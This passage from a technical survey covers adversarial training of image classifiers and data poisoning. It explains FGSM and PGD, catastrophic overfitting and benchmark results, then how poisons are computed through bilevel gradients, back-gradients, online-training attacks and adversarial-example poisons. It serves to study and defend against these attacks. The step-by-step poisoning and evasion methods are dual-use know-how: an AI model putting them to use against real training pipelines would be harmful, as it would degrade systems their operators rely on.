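- minimise over θ: the average over the training set of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is training. For a deep network, FGSM solves the inner problem only roughly. PGD gets closer by repeating the step with a smaller size α and recomputing the gradient each time:

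δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

The attacker starts from δ = 0 or a random point within the budget. If a step changes a pixel by more than ε in either direction, clipping brings the change back to ±ε. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a change that starts at zero reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction, but it can reverse earlier if the gradient changes sign. The loss surface may have several peaks, so a careful attacker also restarts from different random points and keeps the most damaging result.

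Training with PGD is slow because each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. With many steps, it can take ten times as long as ordinary training. Researchers therefore kept returning to FGSM as a faster substitute and worked hard to find out how it fails.

### Label leaking

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. After training with FGSM, the classifier correctly labelled 76.6 per cent of clean images and 88.7 per cent of images attacked by FGSM with a budget of 8 grey levels, so the attack made the images easier for it to classify.

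FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. In logistic regression, for example, the perturbation for one class is the exact negative of the perturbation for the other. A network with enough capacity can learn to recognise such perturbations and infer the label from them, which Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks, whose results are more varied, or one-step attacks that don't use the correct label.

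A later check showed that the MNIST network from 2014 had leaked labels too. At ε = 0.3 it leaked 79 of the 10,000 test labels. Nobody had noticed because that was too few to raise accuracy on attacked digits above accuracy on clean ones.

Their remedy was to train with a one-step attack towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This stopped the leak because the attack no longer used the image's label. The resulting network correctly classified 73.9 per cent of images attacked this way with a budget of 16 grey levels, compared with 29.5 per cent for an ordinary network. But it was not robust to an attack that took many small steps towards the least likely class, which reduced its accuracy to 1.5 per cent, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7 per cent.

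### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step adversarial examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no small change to an image raises the loss much. Or it can develop a form of gradient masking, in which the loss surface curves so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the one-step attack misses the damaging changes nearby. Both outcomes satisfy the training objective equally well.

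They tested the least-likely-class network from 2016 with several attacks, all with the same total budget of 16 grey levels.

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One step, computed on the network itself | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps, computed on the network itself | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

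The last attack uses half its budget on a random direction and still more than doubles the error rate of the first. It also does better than the attack with two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The gradient was larger on average than in an ordinary network, 0.17 against 0.10, so it had not vanished. But the one-step and multi-step attacks now pointed in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

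Tramèr and colleagues responded by computing some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, whose gradients aren't affected by the training. This reduced the error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8 to 33.4 per cent, but raised the error on clean images from 22.0 to 24.2 per cent. An attacker with full access could still defeat the network by taking several steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

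FGSM training seemed unworkable for a while, until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it with a small change in *Fast is better than free*. They started each perturbation from a random point within the budget, took one FGSM step and clipped the result. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Training time |
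|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training can be as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM result supports this when compared with the 45.8 per cent reported for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with their own faster settings scored 4.6 points higher than that FGSM result.

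The networks with zeros in the table became fairly robust, then lost all their robustness within a short stretch of training, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Stopping the first run before the collapse preserved 38.86 per cent accuracy against PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a model's accuracy as its defence collapsed during training. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. A trainer who monitored only FGSM would have thought the defence had suddenly become much better.

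Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the random start only postpones the problem. With the recommended step size, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy against PGD was zero again. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a version of PGD that changed every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, as FGSM does. It was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD, at 50.6 per cent compared with 50.5, so variety was not essential.

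Their explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, because the FGSM step partly undoes the random one. FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they removed the random start and reduced the step from 8/255 to 7/255, they got 45.35 per cent accuracy against PGD, almost the same as the 45.60 per cent with a random start. This is good evidence that the perturbation's length matters more than randomness, at least at this budget.

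The collapse also coincides with a sharp drop in local linearity, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured by the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Their method, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that keeps the two gradients aligned, and it prevented the collapse even at larger budgets. FGSM training works as a defence only while the network stays roughly linear around each image, the same property that makes FGSM a good attack on an ordinary network.

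### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defence that looks strong against FGSM may be worthless, and even PGD can mislead if its settings are badly chosen. Researchers therefore now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four white-box and black-box attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Its creators describe it as "parameter-free, computationally affordable, and user-independent", as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Because users choose no settings, they cannot weaken the test by accident. *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for a particular model, in case new defences become too closely adapted to AutoAttack.

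In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The top models in the three rankings that use a max-norm limit all come from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues.

| Data and budget | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
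| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on about a quarter of the images when an attacker may change each pixel by 3 per cent of its range, and it makes far more mistakes on clean images than the best ordinary model. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared models with the same or similar architectures, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the ranking. In 2014, however, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a model that overfits a small data set but hinders one that already struggles to fit its training data.

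The rankings have also slowed down. As of July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024.

### Single-step training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still study single-step training because it saves time, and catastrophic overfitting is still its main obstacle. Several recent papers offer explanations for this overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to forgetting, finding that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share.

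Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. They argue that the collapsed network has two pathways, one responding to the image and the other to the FGSM perturbation, which contains a pattern that is typical of the class and works like a weak trigger. This is close to label leaking, but also involves a separate pathway inside the network. Fine-tuning on clean images removed the problem only temporarily, while penalizing unusually large deviations among the weights kept training stable.

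The comparison with backdoors shows that perturbations with correct labels, made by a well-meaning trainer, can still teach a network a shortcut. But nobody plants this trigger, and it leads the network to the correct class, so an attacker has no reason to use it. The harm comes from every other perturbation, against which the network has no defence.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a collapsed network may resist FGSM at the ε used in training but fail at a smaller one. A network trained at 8/255 did badly at 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to resist. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar in 2016 and recommended choosing ε at random for each image. *SORA* instead adapts the range of step sizes to the curvature of the loss. It estimates the curvature by comparing two gradients that training computes anyway, so the check adds almost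 no computation. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Measured once per epoch, accuracy against ten-step PGD dropped from 45 to 0.5 per cent without warning. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average to the collapsed state and measured the training loss along the way. The loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its level, while the network lost 69 to 77 per cent of its robustness. Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, and this line had almost no slope to bring the weights back.

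Pan's fix uses a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. At the end of each epoch, the trainer measures accuracy against PGD on held-out images and, if it has dropped too far, replaces the current weights with the average. The method was combined with extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together. Together they reached 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15 per cent on CIFAR-100, where they slightly outperformed a multi-step method with about half the computation. Both figures are well below the RobustBench records, which come from much larger networks.

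The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. The method also relies on PGD to detect the problem, so the trainer still has to run this more compute-intensive attack for occasional checks.

### FGSM as a test

If FGSM finds a change within the budget that makes a model misclassify an image, the model isn't robust on that image, and no stronger attack is needed to show this. A model's accuracy against FGSM is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst change within the same budget, which may be much lower. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one collapsed network classified 76.62 per cent of FGSM examples correctly but none of those from PGD or AutoAttack.

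Using a few more steps doesn't necessarily solve this. During the collapse that Pan recorded, accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86 per cent while accuracy against ten-step PGD fell sharply. Three such steps from the original image cover at most 6/255, so that test could not reach the edge of the 8/255 budget.

FGSM is more informative alongside other attacks, because the comparison can reveal a masked gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports it next to PGD and AutoAttack. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images is a clear warning, as is a white-box FGSM attack that does worse than one transferred from another model. A large gap between FGSM and PGD also warrants a closer look. For such checks, Kurakin and colleagues advise replacing the correct label in the FGSM formula with the model's own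 prediction, so that the perturbation can't reveal the correct label.

FGSM examples also transfer between networks better than examples from stronger attacks. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 network at a budget of 16 grey levels and tested them on another, trained from a different random start. The second network was fooled by 56 per cent of the FGSM examples, compared with 46 per cent for a many-step version of FGSM and 13 per cent for the many-step attack towards the least likely class. They suggested that iterative attacks fit the details of one network's parameters too closely. An attacker who can't see the target model may therefore do better with FGSM than with a stronger attack.

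## Poisoning a linear classifier by following gradients through training

In adversarial training, altered examples make a model more robust because their labels stay correct and the trainer keeps recomputing the alterations. An attacker can use the same gradient methods to choose training examples that make the model worse. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), two years before FGSM, and multiplied a classifier's errors with a single poisoned example.

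### One bad digit among a hundred

The attack targeted a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that puts the boundary between two classes where it leaves the widest margin on both sides. Examples well clear of the margin on their own side don't affect the boundary, which is determined by the remaining examples, called support vectors.

Biggio and colleagues trained SVMs to distinguish three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each SVM had 100 training images. The attacker had another 500 validation images on which to measure the damage, and proceeded as follows:

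1. Copy a training image of one digit, such as a 7, and label it as the other digit, a 1.
2. Retrain the SVM with this poison included.
3. Compute how the loss on the validation images would change with each pixel of the poison.
4. Move the poison a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while the same examples remain support vectors. If the poison stops being a support vector, it no longer affects the boundary and the attack stalls.

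In the example runs, one poison raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The mislabelled digit from step 1 did much less harm on its own, so most of the damage came from the gradient steps, which gradually made the poison look like its false label. For example, the lower stroke of the 7 straightened towards a 1, and the lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8.

Across many random training sets, the error rose steadily with the number of poisoning points but varied widely between runs. Biggio and colleagues attributed this variation to the small data sets. Small training sets probably also help the attacker, since 100 images only weakly constrain a classifier with 784 pixel weights.

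The threat model also favors the attacker, who knows the learning algorithm and all the training data and chooses the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data instead. Controlling the label is harder. For example, a spammer can send a filter any message, but the filter's users decide whether to mark it as spam.

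### An optimisation problem inside another

Write x for the poison's pixel values, T(θ, x) for the training loss on the clean examples plus the poison, and V(θ) for the loss on the clean validation examples. The attacker's problem is then to

- maximise V(θ*) over x
- where θ* is the θ that minimises T(θ, x)

The second line of this bilevel problem is the victim's ordinary training, which must be rerun whenever the attacker changes x. The poison does not appear in V, so it can raise the validation loss only by changing θ*.

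Demontis and colleagues derive the gradient in three steps. The first is the chain rule. Let v be the gradient of V with respect to the parameters, and let D be the table of rates at which each trained parameter changes with each pixel of the poison. The gradient that the attacker needs is

∇ₓV = Dv

The vector v is easy to compute, but D describes how the outcome of training depends on one training example, and there is no direct formula for that.

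The second step uses the fact that training has finished. At θ*, the slope of T with respect to every parameter is zero, which is called the stationarity condition. If the attacker moves the poison slightly and the victim retrains, the slopes must be zero again at the new θ*. Moving the poison changes the slopes directly, at rates given by a matrix M of mixed second derivatives of T (once by pixel, once by parameter). It also changes them indirectly by moving θ*, at rates DH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of T with respect to the parameters. The two effects must cancel:

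M + DH = 0, and so D = −MH⁻¹

The third step substitutes this into the chain rule:

∇ₓV = −M H⁻¹ v

The corresponding gradient for FGSM is ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), which takes one forward and one backward pass through a model whose θ is already fixed. The poisoning gradient needs much more:

| Quantity | Meaning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| θ* | The parameters after training on the poisoned data | A training run for every step of the attack |
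| v | The effect of each parameter on the validation loss | One forward and one backward pass over the validation set |
| H⁻¹ | How far the trained parameters shift when the slopes change | Time proportional to p³ and memory to p² for p parameters, if inverted directly |
| M | How moving the poison changes the slopes | Second derivatives of the poison's training loss |

A linear classifier for MNIST has 785 parameters, counting the bias, so its Hessian has about 616,000 entries and fits easily in memory. A small network with 450,000 parameters has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries, which take up about 810 gigabytes at four bytes each.

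Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the attacker can avoid the full matrix by solving Hu = v for the vector u with an iterative method that only multiplies H by vectors. The difference between two ordinary gradients, taken at slightly different parameters, approximates each product well. This takes far less memory but still assumes that the victim has trained to a stationary point.

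### A worked example with six points

Suppose a classifier has a single input feature. Class A has training examples at −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, and class B has them at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The classifier puts its threshold midway between the class means, −1 and 1, and assigns anything below the threshold to A. The threshold is 0, and all six examples are on the correct side.

The attacker adds one poison at x, labelled A. The mean of class A becomes (x − 3)/4, and the threshold moves to

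½ · [(x − 3)/4 + 1] = (1 + x)/8

At x = 6, the threshold is 0.875, and the classifier assigns the clean B example at 0.8 to class A.

The general formula gives the same rate. The mean of class A is the number m that minimises half the sum of squared distances to the class's examples. The second derivative of this half-sum with respect to m is 4, with each example contributing 1, so H = 4. Moving the poison by one unit changes the first derivative by −1, so M = −1. The mean therefore moves at a rate of −MH⁻¹ = 1/4, and the threshold moves at half that rate, 1/8.

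With n clean examples in class A, still averaging −1, H becomes n + 1 and the threshold moves to (1 + x)/(2(n + 1)). One poison at x = 6 then has less and less effect:

| Clean examples in class A | Threshold after one poison at 6 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 |
| 30 | 0.113 |
| 300 | 0.012 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

With 300 clean examples in class A, the attacker needs 100 poisons to keep the threshold at 0.875. The poisons then make up a quarter of the class, the same fraction as one poison added to three clean examples.

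The example also shows why limits on the poison's values matter. If every feature had to lie between −1.2 and 1.2, one poison could move the threshold only to 0.275, and the attacker would need nine poisons to misclassify the example at 0.8. Biggio and colleagues had to impose such a limit because, with a linear SVM, the validation loss can keep rising as the poison moves further away.

To make the original classifier assign the B example at 0.8 to class A, an inference-time attacker would have to move it by slightly more than 0.8, then repeat the process for every other input. The poisoner acts only once, after which the classifier gets every B input between 0 and 0.875 wrong, including inputs the attacker has never seen. Any A inputs in that range are now classified correctly, and inputs above 0.875 are unaffected.

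A poison at 6 would be easy to notice among values of about 1, and it would barely affect a more robust training rule. If the classifier used medians instead of means, the median of class A would move only from −1.0 to −0.9, and the threshold from 0 to 0.05. Poisons closer to the clean data are harder to exclude, but each one shifts the threshold less.

### Surrogates for the two kinds of attack

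Demontis and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with the same algorithm, a version of PGD, changing only the gradient. They used the ordinary input gradient for inference-time attacks and −MH⁻¹v for poisoning.

| Data | Attack | Training examples | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8s and 9s | Inference-time | 5,900 | Change of Euclidean length up to 5 |
| Drebin (Android apps) | Inference-time | 30,000 | Up to 30 added features |
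| MNIST 8s and 9s | Poisoning | 500 | Up to 125 poisons, or 20% of the enlarged set |
| Faces | Poisoning | 300 | Up to 20% poisons |

In the Drebin tests, the attacker could add features to malware but not remove any, so that the malware would still work. The face classifiers had to distinguish one well-photographed person from five others. MNIST is the only data set in both halves of the comparison, and even there the poisoned models had less than a tenth as much training data. The absolute error rates therefore do not show which kind of attack is stronger, but the patterns of transfer are easier to compare.

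Three measures explain most of these patterns. One is the size of the target's gradient, which limits how much any small change can raise the loss. Another is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Under a limit ε on Euclidean length, the linear approximation predicts that a transferred attack raises the target's loss by

ε × (size of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle)

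A white-box attack has a cosine of 1, and a transferred attack with a cosine of 0.5 has half the predicted effect. The last measure is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh data from the same source. If it varies a lot, the attacker may be climbing toward a peak in the surrogate's loss that doesn't exist in the target's. For poisoning, the same measures apply to the validation loss and its gradient with respect to the poison.

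Strong regularisation made the target models' gradients smaller and the models harder to attack at both training and inference time. Larger gradients meant greater vulnerability only among models trained with the same algorithm. In the inference-time tests on digits, for example, a logistic regression model had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

The best surrogate depends on the kind of attack. For inference-time attacks, strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average. They worked about as well with only 20 per cent of the surrogate data, so an attacker needs very little information about the target. For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target. For most classifiers, the poisoning objective varied little between training sets, which made alignment more important, and similarly regularised models were better aligned.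 A poisoner therefore benefits from knowing how strongly the target is regularised.

The evidence for matching the surrogate to the target is weaker than the evidence for using simple surrogates in attacks at inference time. On MNIST, strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates were exceptions, since their poisons transferred better to linear targets in general. On faces, weakly and strongly regularised surrogates did not clearly differ, perhaps because the training sets were small.

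Some transferred poisons did more damage than poisons computed on the target itself, so full knowledge of the victim's model does not guarantee the best attack. The objective has several local maxima, and gradient ascent on a smoother surrogate can reach a higher one.

Small changes to nearly every pixel of a digit easily fooled random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. This worked because each tree compares individual pixels with thresholds, some of which are very close to ordinary pixel values. One tree classified a digit as an 8 whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. But the forests in the poisoning tests, which had 100 trees instead of 30, largely withstood poisons made on other models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that forests have enough capacity to fit a few odd training examples without changing their answers elsewhere, and that the same may be true of neural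 networks.

### Why the method did not scale to deep networks

The derivation assumes that training ends where all the slopes are zero. Training a deep network usually stops before that point, which makes the formula for D unreliable. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption. Their back-gradient method trains the surrogate for a limited number of steps, then works backward through those steps and accumulates the poison's effect on each update. It recomputes the earlier parameters along the way, so it does not have to store them all.

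The method worked on simpler models. With 1,000 MNIST training images, a poisoning rate below 6 per cent almost doubled the error of a ten-class logistic regression model. When the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s, a rate below 4 per cent raised the error on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent and hardly affected the other digits.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. When they added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 training images of three digits, the network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. In the same test, the error of a logistic regression model rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent. Ten poisoned examples is a small number, so this experiment alone could not show that deep networks resist poisoning.

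Larger tests pointed the same way. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the back-gradient attack on the whole of MNIST with poisons equal to 3 per cent of the training set:

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Loss of accuracy | Time to compute the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points | 27 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 points | 239 hours |
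| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points | 2,153 hours |

The last attack took about 90 days of computation to cause nine extra errors in 10,000 images. It took so long partly because the method optimises poisons one at a time, so a larger training set requires more poisons and a longer attack. Lu and colleagues also found that the SVM attack of 2012 and the back-gradient attack grew weaker on larger sets of 1s and 7s, even though the share of poisons stayed at 3 per cent. In the six-point example, a fixed share of poisons has the same effect whatever the size of the training set, so dilution cannot be the whole explanation. Early experiments with 100 or 1,000 images therefore exaggerated the threat to models trained on full data sets.

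Deep networks are also harder to poison because their training loss has many local minima. Poisons that fit one trained network too closely may fail on a network trained from a different random start. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) addresses this by restarting the surrogate's training every few steps, which produces poisons that still work on a freshly trained network.

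In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients through an entire training run. Plain automatic differentiation would have to store every intermediate result, which takes terabytes even for MNIST. Their algorithm saves a few states of the run and recomputes the others from them as needed. With standard training, the gradients were often infinite or useless because the outcome changes too abruptly as the data change. Adjusting the training routine, for example by scaling down the network's final outputs, made the outcome vary smoothly enough for the gradients to help.

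With such gradients, Engstrom and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 78 per cent, whereas the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91 per cent. A real attacker cannot usually adjust the victim's training routine to make it smoother, so the result is best read as a worst case. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) still uses poisoning on MNIST to test ways of approximating these gradients with less computation.

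### Poisoning a model that keeps learning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker submits all the poisons before training starts. But some systems never stop training. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or reject its verdicts. An attacker could poison it gradually by repeatedly sending false feedback.

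Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied an attacker who can see the model's current parameters and alter each batch of data before the model trains on it. Unlike an ordinary poisoner, this attacker can read θ, as in white-box FGSM. The mathematics becomes easier as well. One update with learning rate β moves the parameters by −β times the batch's gradient, so the poison's effect on the validation loss after that update is approximately

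∇ₓV = −βMv

The learning rate has replaced the inverse Hessian, since the attacker looks only one update ahead instead of to the end of training.

A single update does little damage, however, and an operator who monitors accuracy can stop the training when it begins to fall. Pang and colleagues therefore split the attack into two phases. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a chosen future batch, called the trigger batch, with respect to the parameters. Training on that batch changes the validation loss by about −β(v·g). Normally v and g point in similar directions, so the validation loss falls. In the first phase, the attacker alters many batches so that training on them lowers v·g while keeping accuracy nearly steady. In the second phase, the model trains on the trigger batch, and the validation loss jumps. The attacker alters the images with PGD, but follows the gradient of this training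 objective instead of the gradient of the loss on the image.

The tests used a ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs. The poisoned trigger batches below had a budget of 16/255.

| Trigger batch | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no first phase | 83.38% | 84.07% |
| Clean, after the first phase | 80.90% | 76.94% |
| Poisoned, no first phase | 83.38% | 80.85% |
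| Poisoned, after the first phase | 80.02% | 71.10% |

In the second row, the model loses about four points by training on a batch of ordinary images that would otherwise have improved it slightly. This drop depends on the order of the data, which an attacker who poisons a fixed data set cannot plan because the trainer normally shuffles the examples.

In these runs, the attacker altered every image in every batch of the first phase, which is a lot of control even if the phase is short compared with the model's whole history. In a separate test in which the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, the trigger still reduced accuracy from 81.37 to 75.14 per cent. Pang and colleagues got some larger drops by also raising the optimiser's momentum, but an attacker who controls only the data could not change that setting.

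Accuracy fell much further, from 82.09 to 27.66 per cent in one update, in their simulation of federated learning. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send proposed parameter updates to a central server. The attacker altered the updates themselves, so this was an attack on training but not data poisoning in the narrower sense. Limiting the size of each update helped. With the strictest limit tested, accuracy after the trigger was 80.98 per cent, but strict limits also slow honest training.

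Monitoring accuracy gives little protection because most of the drop comes in a single update. The operator can restore a copy saved just before the trigger batch, but that copy has already been through the first phase and may fail again on a similar batch. To recover safely, the operator has to restore a copy from before the first altered batch, and the accuracy record may not show when that batch arrived.

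## The same image perturbations moved into the training set

In Lu and colleagues' tests, poisons computed through an entire training run hardly affected deep networks. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) did far more damage with a simpler method in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They computed ordinary adversarial examples on a trained model, kept the correct labels, and trained a new network on the altered images. The new network classified only 6.25 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, worse than guessing.

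### Poisons from a fixed model

In this threat model, the poisoner can change every training image by up to ε = 8/255 but can't change the labels, and doesn't know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training settings. The victim trains from scratch on the altered images. Finding the most harmful changes is a bilevel problem, because their effect depends on a training run that hasn't happened yet. Fowl and colleagues solved an easier problem instead:

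- maximise Σ J(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the changes δᵢ, with every ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ* stands for the parameters of a crafting model, which the poisoner trains on the clean images and then keeps fixed. Since θ* doesn't depend on the poisons, the poisoner doesn't need to invert a Hessian or backpropagate through a training run. The sum also splits into a separate problem for each image, each of which is an ordinary inference-time attack.

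The drawback is that the victim's accuracy no longer appears in the objective. Nothing in the formula guarantees that images which fool the crafting model will harm a network trained on them, so only experiments can show whether the method works. Fowl and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the crafting model and trained other ResNet-18s from new random starts:

| Training images (ε = 8/255) | Accuracy on clean test images |
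|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% |
| With random noise | 90.52% |
| FGSM, one step | 76.35% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 16.53% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 9.87% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |

The 250-step poisons also worked on four other architectures, reducing their accuracies to between 6.11 and 10.98 per cent. With half the budget, the ResNet-18's accuracy still fell to 40.14 per cent. Training the crafting model and computing the poisons typically took about six hours on four graphics cards. The comparison with earlier attacks is uneven because Lu and colleagues' attacker added poisons equal to 3 per cent of the training set, while this one alters the whole set.

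### Why one step makes a weak poison

The FGSM result is the most direct evidence of how much it matters whether images are perturbed before or after training. Perturbing the training set with FGSM raised the error rate only from about 5 to 24 per cent. At inference, a single FGSM step made the 2014 CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87 per cent of test images, though that was a different network and the perturbation budget was scaled differently.

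An inference-time attacker has to push an image across a trained network's decision boundary into any wrong class, whereas a poisoner alters images before the network has learned its boundaries. When the poisoner adds a faint pattern to a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the pattern does harm only if the network learns to rely on it instead of on the dog. Similar patterns must therefore recur across many dog pictures and be easy to learn. A single gradient step from the original image lowers the "dog" score of the model used to craft the pattern. Further steps recompute the gradient and can build up features of another class.

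The PGD results fit this account. Accuracy kept falling between 50 and 250 steps, presumably long after the crafting model had begun to misclassify nearly every image. The extra steps would have added little to an inference-time attack, but they made the poisons much stronger.

Poor transfer seems a less likely explanation for the weakness of FGSM poisons, because Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM examples fool other networks more often than examples from many-step attacks do. The random image transformations that Fowl and colleagues applied while computing the PGD poisons also seem a less likely explanation for those poisons' strength, because a similar many-step attack without the transformations still reduced accuracy to 6.96 per cent. It remains unclear why FGSM poisons hurt some architectures much more than others. GoogLeNet's accuracy, for example, fell to 47.50 per cent.

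### Useful features under the wrong label

The poisoned networks fit their training data. The ResNet-18 classified 99.99 per cent of the poisons correctly, but only 6.16 per cent of their clean originals. The clean images are adversarial examples for this network, since each lies within 8/255 of its poisoned version, which the network almost always classifies correctly.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with an idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers use non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class of a natural image but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack makes a dog look like a cat to the crafting model by adding non-robust cat features. A network that trains on the result, with the label "dog", learns to associate those features with dogs, so it classifies clean images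 of cats as dogs.

Fowl and colleagues tested this with class-targeted poisons, which push every image of one class towards the same wrong class, such as cats towards "frog" and frogs towards "truck". The victim model confused the same pairs of classes as the crafting model, as the explanation predicts.

Fowl and colleagues also replaced each poison's label with the class that the crafting model assigned to it. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25 to 78.98 per cent, or to 75.69 per cent when the label was the crafting model's full list of probabilities. Most of this recovery must come from the perturbed images themselves, rather than from what the new labels reveal about the crafting model's decision boundaries. When they had the crafting model label photographs of house numbers and trained a network on those, it reached only 30.19 per cent on CIFAR-10. Relabelling is no use as a defence,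 because a victim who could train the crafting model would already have the clean data.

In another test with corrected labels, they removed every picture of a cat from the training set. The network still recognised clean pictures of cats, although it had learned about cats only from pictures of another class perturbed towards "cat".

Finally, they computed poisons on a crafting model that had undergone adversarial training and so relied less on non-robust features. Victim models trained on these poisons still reached 81.79 per cent accuracy. An attack on such a crafting model has fewer non-robust features to exploit, and the perturbation budget is too small to make a dog look convincingly like a cat.

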